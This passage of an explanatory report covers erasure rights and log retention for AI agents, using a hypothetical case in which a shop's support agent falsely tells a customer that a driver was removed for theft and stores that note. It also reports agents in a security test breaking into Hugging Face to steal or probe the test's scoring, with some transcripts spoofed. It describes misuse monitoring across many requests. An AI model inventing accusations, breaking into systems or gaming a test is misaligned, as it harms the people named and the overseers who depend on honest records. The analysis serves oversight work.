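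The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed it as pending, with the last update dated June 2025. This procedure is too slow for anyone who needs a false statement removed before a job interview.

Holmen knew about the reply because he had asked the question himself, but Hale would depend on Nair or the shop to tell him. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised a similar concern about AI agents that people connect to their email. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) says that people who write to such a user are unlikely to know that an agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained this way but have now promised the regulator not to. If they keep that promise, the shop's email to Nair's brother is less likely to end up in a training set.

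### Does a model contain personal data?

The right to erasure applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models contain none. Training turns text into numerical relationships between fragments of words, which in the authority's view lack the "necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024).

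Five months later the EDPB (2024), the board of EU data protection authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024, concluding that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should assess each one separately. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in its training data or extract their data by asking it questions.

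Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data*, from a Swiss law firm, proposes judging whether a model contains personal data by the prompts people are reasonably likely to use. An employer is likely to ask "Who is Tom Hale?" but unlikely to enter most of Nair's caption and ask the model to finish it. Under this approach, the same model could contain personal data in one application but not in another.

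The EDPB's view seems more convincing. If a model reliably gives Hale's address whenever someone asks, spreading the address across millions of parameters does not protect him. He would still have some deletion rights under Hamburg's view. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, the Hamburg authority accepts that people can ask providers and operators to delete or correct an AI system's inputs and outputs. The two sides therefore disagree about the model itself, not about the shop's tickets, traces and notes.

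The dispute also affects businesses that use models built by others. If personal data can be extracted from a model, a business may have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, Simmons & Simmons expects this check to take considerable effort. In *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet*, Statens It, the Danish government's IT agency, found no court or regulatory decisions on how thorough the check must be. It concluded that government bodies could lawfully use Microsoft's Copilot for the purposes they had assessed, but that some legal risk remained.

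Courts have reached conflicting answers to a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not a copy of the photographs used to train it. Neither decision settles whether a model contains personal data. The Munich reasoning would help someone whose details a model repeats word for word, but probably not Holmen, whose story ChatGPT seems to have invented.

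Even if a model contains personal data, an authority would have to choose a proportionate remedy. For a single sentence about a delivery driver, an authority seems far more likely to require an output filter than to order a company to retrain a large model.

### How organisations handle erasure requests

In 2025, 32 authorities checked how organisations apply the right to erasure. Their joint report (EDPB, 2026) draws on questionnaires from 764 controllers. Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 only gathered facts, according to IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*.

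The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Delete and Disclose* that many of the controllers follow good practices. But many authorities found organisations with no procedure for handling requests or an incomplete one, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026). Some controllers had trouble weighing erasure against other people's rights. Others anonymised data instead of deleting them, with mixed success. If the shop replaced Hale's name with "the driver" but left the date and route in the ticket, his colleagues would still recognise him.

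The sample is large, but it includes only organisations that answered a regulator's questions, and those with the worst practices had good reason to stay silent or describe themselves generously. A questionnaire also can't establish whether deleted text is gone. An employee could truthfully report a sound deletion procedure without knowing that the agent framework had saved the conversation seven times.

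### Proposed changes to the GDPR

On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many companies already claim this basis, though lawyers dispute whether current law allows it.

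This could affect erasure because objecting is one of the grounds for it. The European Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right to object, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. The group noyb complains in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the member states' text merely refers to the existing right, which applies only in certain cases. Under that text, a company could refuse some objections that the Commission's version would have required it to accept.

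noyb's phrase "digital expropriation" seems too strong as far as erasure is concerned. A legal basis for using data does not remove the duty to keep them accurate, so the shop would still have to deal with a false note about Hale. The member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations would follow.

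### Deletion and removal in the United States

Suppose instead that the shop is in California. The state's Consumer Privacy Act applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data, so many furniture shops are exempt. A covered business must normally respond to a deletion request within 45 days. But the right extends only to information the business collected from the person making the request. The shop's agent made up the accusation, so Hale could not use this right to have it deleted.

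He would do better with California's separate right to correct inaccurate information, which has no such limit. The state's regulations let a business delete disputed information instead of correcting it, as long as this does not harm the person. Virginia's deletion right covers data a business obtained about someone from other sources, but it excludes people acting as employees, so it probably would not cover a driver on his route.

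Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, so a company there cannot refuse a user's deletion request just by arguing that a model holds only numbers. But the law doesn't explain how to remove the information, and the deletion right still covers only what the company collected from that user.

The state also runs a deletion system for data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. One request from a resident goes to every registered broker. The system opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting any data they later acquire about the same person. The deletion requirement covers information from any source, with exceptions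 that include public records and credit reports. The system would help Hale if a broker had added the accusation to a profile of him. But none of the companies holding the nine copies in the original example is likely to be a data broker.

The federal Take It Down Act sets a much shorter deadline but covers only intimate images, including realistic AI fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

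The victim has to find the image before the 48 hours can begin, and a cropped version may not count as identical. The Act does not cover email, and it provides no way to remove the image from an agent's private logs. The deadline leaves platforms little time to check a request, so some will probably remove lawful images to be safe. Hale could not use the Act because the accusation against him is text.

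### Applying the law to the nine copies

The table assumes that the shop, Hale and Nair are all in the EU. Nair could make similar requests about her own data, such as her name and order.

| Copy | Whom Hale could ask | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | The shop, which passes the request on | Nothing after about a month, unless the provider flagged the text or must keep it by law |
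| Operator's trace | The shop | Test datasets built from the trace, if nobody checks them |
| Support ticket | The shop | A restricted copy, as evidence |
| Notification email | The shop, for its own copy | The emails in Nair's and her brother's mailboxes |
| Staff chat | The shop | Earlier exports |
| Backup | The shop | The copy, out of use until the next overwrite |
| Agent memory | The shop | Later replies and notes that repeat the accusation, if the shop misses them |
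| Screenshot | Nair and the social network | Reposts and saved copies |
| Training set | Whoever gathered the text | Downloaded copies and models already trained on it |

Hale's rights are strongest against the shop. He could send it requests about seven of the nine copies, and it also has the agent's note, which could do him the most harm.

The GDPR does not apply to people who use data for purely personal purposes, so Nair and her brother can keep the emails. The exemption does not cover Nair's public post, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that publishing information about people on an open web page is not a purely personal activity. Hale could ask Nair to delete the caption, though she might answer that she has a right to complain publicly about a business. He could also ask the social network to delete it. His case may be stronger since December 2025, when the same court held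 that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, but a court might not treat a social network the same way.

Deleting the caption from the training set would be the most difficult. The holder may be a US nonprofit that doubts the GDPR applies to it, or it may rely on the research exception. That exception would require it to argue that deletion would seriously impair its work, which is not very plausible for one caption. In practice, Hale would first have to find out that the caption was in the collection.

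Hale may get more from a request to a search engine. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019* (2019) explain how Article 17 applies to "delisting", which removes a page from the search results for someone's name. The page stays online, and people can still find it with other search terms or, in many cases, from outside the EU. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must delist a page if the person proves that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that they don't need to win a lawsuit first. The shop's apology in the ticket would be good evidence of the inaccuracy, so Hale should ask the shop for a copy before asking it to delete anything.

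## How long to keep records: the case for and against

Tom Hale needs the support ticket as evidence. The furniture shop also has a reason to keep records, because the agent may accuse another driver until someone finds out why it called Hale a thief.

### What investigators need

The false reply has at least three possible causes. The order note, which recorded that Hale came off the route, may have been too vague. The software that passes notes to the model may have cut this one short. Or the model may have received a clear note and guessed. Each fault needs a different repair, but all three could have produced the same message to Priya Nair. To tell them apart, staff need the note as the order system returned it, the text that reached the model and the reasoning the model wrote before it answered.

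Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that assembles prompts, along with times, session identifiers and the model version. They would also keep tool errors and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Developers would keep a list of the changes in each new version, so that investigators could check whether an update caused a problem.

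One proposal is to store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Agents with riskier jobs, such as helping people make financial decisions, could have longer periods from the start. Incident reports could include redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the rest.

The agent's written reasoning is the least reliable part of such a log, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks this reasoning below records of tool calls, and records from outside the firm highest. The paper lists ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs to reconstruct one decision by a trading agent. None of the studies it reviewed kept all ten.

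One of the ten is a record of when a statement entered the agent's memory and which later decisions used it. In their fictional example, an agent reads an altered headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys shares on days 3 and 5. A reviewer without this record might explain the first purchase and miss the second. The shop would need the same kind of record to find every customer whose reply drew on the note "driver removed for theft".

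Even with good records, the cause of a failure may be unclear. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs involving several agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

A case from July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from records. OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that they did so to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They examined records from about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This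 explanation differs from OpenAI's and could point to a different remedy.

The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and published their report on 26 August. If OpenAI had deleted the records after 30 days, those from 7 July would have been gone by 6 August.

About 7% of the transcripts that researchers examined were spoofed, noze reports. An agent should therefore have no way to edit its own log, and the operator should send a copy to a system the agent cannot reach. The researchers also depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI redacted parts of their report. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

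This case is a strong argument for keeping logs of a company's own tests, but a weaker one for keeping customers' conversations, which probably contain much more about people like Nair and Hale.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems to record events automatically. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they need not include the full text of every conversation.

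On the current timetable, the six-month minimum does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that rated drivers' performance would.

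Securities and Exchange Commission rules already require US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep business communications and records of orders for at least three years, and some core accounting records for six. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the firm can't rely on a provider's 30-day log. Such records show what a firm ordered, when, and who placed the order, but Ren and colleagues argue that they no longer show why once an AI agent makes the decision.

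Public bodies have a further reason to keep records. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that US agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of how they used AI.

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess companies' efforts to prevent crime involving AI. In the memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and decided, and of what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo cites zero data retention as one choice to examine. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.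 They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and suppliers.

Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of keeping records. The memo could still influence companies, because prosecutors consider such controls when they decide whether to bring charges. A company with zero data retention at its provider could probably give prosecutors a good answer if it kept its own traces, but it would have more trouble if it had turned those off too.

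Cautious lawyers may respond by advising companies to keep everything, though the memo does not require it. Robinson considers it an open question how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies make to comply with privacy laws. Under the memo, companies also get credit for detecting misconduct early enough to fix and report it. Checking a month of logs every day may serve that purpose better than keeping three years of logs unread.

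### What deletion protects against

The main argument for deleting records is that they can reach people the company never meant to have them. Thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases, a court gave publishers access to ChatGPT conversations, and Character.AI is selling its users' chats along with its business. Companies can also reuse old text, for example by letting an agent search closed tickets. The GDPR adds a legal reason, since it lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose.

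A shorter retention period reduces some of these risks more than others. A 30-day limit would not have protected the recent chats in DeepSeek's open database, but it would have left a buyer of Character.AI with far fewer old chats. In a lawsuit, a company can't hand over text it deleted before it had a duty to preserve it, but that text may be what an injured person needed to prove a claim.

A company could abuse deletion to destroy evidence of its own mistakes. A fixed deletion schedule that the company publishes in advance and applies to every conversation is harder to misuse than deletion at a manager's discretion.

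### The dispute over zero data retention

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI adopted different policies for business customers who want the provider to store nothing. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its strongest models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and now also covers their successors. Little changed for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their text, but organisations that had relied on zero data retention could no longer use it for these models.

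Anthropic's reason for keeping records is that some attacks can be seen only by looking at many requests together. Someone may try hundreds of versions of a forbidden question, or divide a spying campaign into tasks that each look harmless.

An attacker is easier to identify from many requests than from a few. Suppose an automatic check flags 5% of harmless requests and 15% of an attacker's as slightly suspicious. One flagged request is weak evidence of an attack, but over 200 requests an ordinary customer would have about ten flagged, and seldom more than 16, while an attacker would have about 30. If the attacker spread these requests over a month, a provider that could look back only one day would usually see about seven requests, one of them flagged, and couldn't tell the attacker from an ordinary customer.

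In this example, though, the provider could delete the text immediately and keep only the results of the check. It would need the text to run a better check on last week's requests, or to let a person decide whether a flagged customer is a criminal or a security researcher. Anthropic already kept such results under zero data retention, so it apparently didn't consider the results enough.

Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company wrote in a risk report that the retention policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

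OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Automated systems examine the text and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can see the full alert and decide whether to share the text, for instance to appeal against a penalty. OpenAI argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve.

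The companies agree about the risk. Axios reports that OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's system also needs stored text to connect the two. Under its current terms, customers who combine zero data retention with Private Safety Processing must provide storage that they control, so "zero" describes what OpenAI keeps. The accusation against Hale could still be stored in the shop's cloud account, with its own risk of exposure.

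Anthropic moved in the same direction in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Automatic checks still run over a moving window of past requests, but the alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. More than 100 customers helped design it, including large banks whose rules restrict who may see certain information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to deal with the alerts.

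Until that system is ready, Anthropic says eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. A support agent that talks to the public might not qualify. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer, and may then keep the text in encrypted logs on its own systems. Staff may read those logs only if the law requires it.

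The remaining disagreement is mostly about the default and who handles the alerts. Anthropic keeps the text from its strongest models unless it expressly authorises an exception, while OpenAI offers approved customers zero retention unless OpenAI withdraws that option. If customers store the records, a dishonest one could ignore alerts about itself or tamper with the records. An attack that runs through several companies' accounts may also be harder to piece together if each company holds its own part. But a customer whose password has been stolen needs to receive the alert.

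Neither company's announcement gives detection rates, but an outside team could measure them. The team could hide staged attacks in ordinary traffic, each split across many requests and accounts, and run the same traffic through three systems: one that checks each request separately, one that uses storage held by customers, and one that uses human reviewers and storage held by the provider. Anthropic's case for provider retention would be strong if the third system caught many more attacks than the second at the same rate of false alarms. If the two performed about equally, customers would have little reason to accept provider retention.

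The team could also vary how far back the systems look. If a seven-day window caught nearly as many attacks as a 30-day one, Anthropic could delete the text 23 days sooner. OpenAI could measure how often it penalises legitimate researchers because it cannot read what they wrote, and how many of those decisions it reverses on appeal. Both companies could let auditors try to reach customers' text using an employee's permissions.

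Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention may prevent a full investigation, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. That seems sensible for deliberate attacks, but the rules would not prevent honest mistakes such as the accusation against Hale.

### A schedule for the shop's agent

The shop could keep the full text briefly and then remove detail in steps, instead of setting one retention period for everything. The following schedule covers the agent's log, though the same approach could work for tickets.

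| When | What the shop keeps | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | Full prompts, tool results, reasoning and replies | Staff can reconstruct almost any mistake | A thief could get names and accusations |
| Day 31 to one year | Redacted text | Staff can still find repeated errors | Nobody can search for Hale by name |
| Years two and three | Metadata and hashes | Staff can identify the model version and check copies | The text that could explain a mistake |
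| After a complaint or incident | The full record of that conversation, in a separate store | Evidence for Hale and for the shop | That record lasts longer |
| At every deletion | No summaries, index entries, notes or test cases made from the deleted text | The agent stops reusing it | Some useful memories |

Redaction would protect Hale from other readers by turning the accusation into something like "the shop removed [driver] for stealing from customers". A manager could still notice that the agent had blamed six drivers for theft that year. But if Hale asked in month five whether the agent had written about him, staff could no longer find out by searching for his name. They would need the date or a ticket number, which Nair would have in her email.

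The metadata would include the time, the model version and the tools the agent used. A hash would let the shop check a copy that someone else had kept. If Nair produced the agent's message two years later, staff could compare its hash with the stored one. The text has to match exactly, so an email would work better than words retyped from a screenshot. The shop should also include a secret key when calculating each hash. Without one, anyone who got hold of the hashes could guess at short messages and check each guess by hashing it.

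We can use the harm model to compare this schedule with simpler ones. Suppose the log contains the conversation about Hale and 1,000 ordinary ones, and each record is exposed an average of 0.05 times a year. Exposing the accusation does one unit of harm, and exposing an ordinary conversation does 0.01. Suppose also that redacting a record removes 90% of the harm of exposing it, and that exposing only its metadata does 1% of the harm of exposing the full text.

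Records also have benefits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone complains, and that if they do, the full text lets the shop prevent five units of later harm. Half of complaints arrive in the first 30 days, 40% in the rest of the first year, and 10% in the next two years. Redacted text is 60% as useful as full text, and metadata is 20% as useful. All these numbers are invented.

| Policy | Harm from stored copies | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
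|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full text for 30 days, then nothing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The schedule above | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Full text for three years | 1.65 | 0.50 | −1.15 |

Keeping everything for three years does worst because all 1,001 conversations can leak, but only one is likely to help an investigation. The benefits of keeping records would have to be about 13 times as large for that policy to beat the schedule. They might be that large for an agent that moves large sums of money or controls dangerous equipment, where one unexplained failure could be disastrous. A broker would have to keep its messages to clients anyway, because redacting them after 30 days would break the three-year rule.

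The schedule also depends on good redaction. If the software missed every name and address, the stored copies would cause 0.56 units of harm and prevent 0.46, so the shop would do better to delete the text after 30 days. The shop should check a sample of the redacted text by hand before relying on the later steps.

The hold after a complaint adds little risk. If only two people can open the separate store, and its exposure rate is 0.01 a year, keeping the accusation there for three years adds 0.03 units. The shop should review each hold every six months, since otherwise nobody may remember to end it. It should also copy the agent's false note into that store and then delete the original from the agent's memory, so that Hale keeps his evidence and the agent can no longer repeat the accusation.

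In this model, deleting derived copies matters far more than the retention period. Suppose the agent retrieves the note once a month and repeats the accusation 45% of the time. Over three years, this adds about 16.2 units of harm. If the shop deletes the note when the full text expires after 30 days, the added harm falls to about 0.44 units. That reduction is more than ten times the gap between the best and worst policies in the table.

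To make this deletion automatic, the agent should save the conversation's number with every note, summary and test case it makes from that conversation. The deletion program should remove them before it removes the original conversation, which may contain the only correction of their errors.
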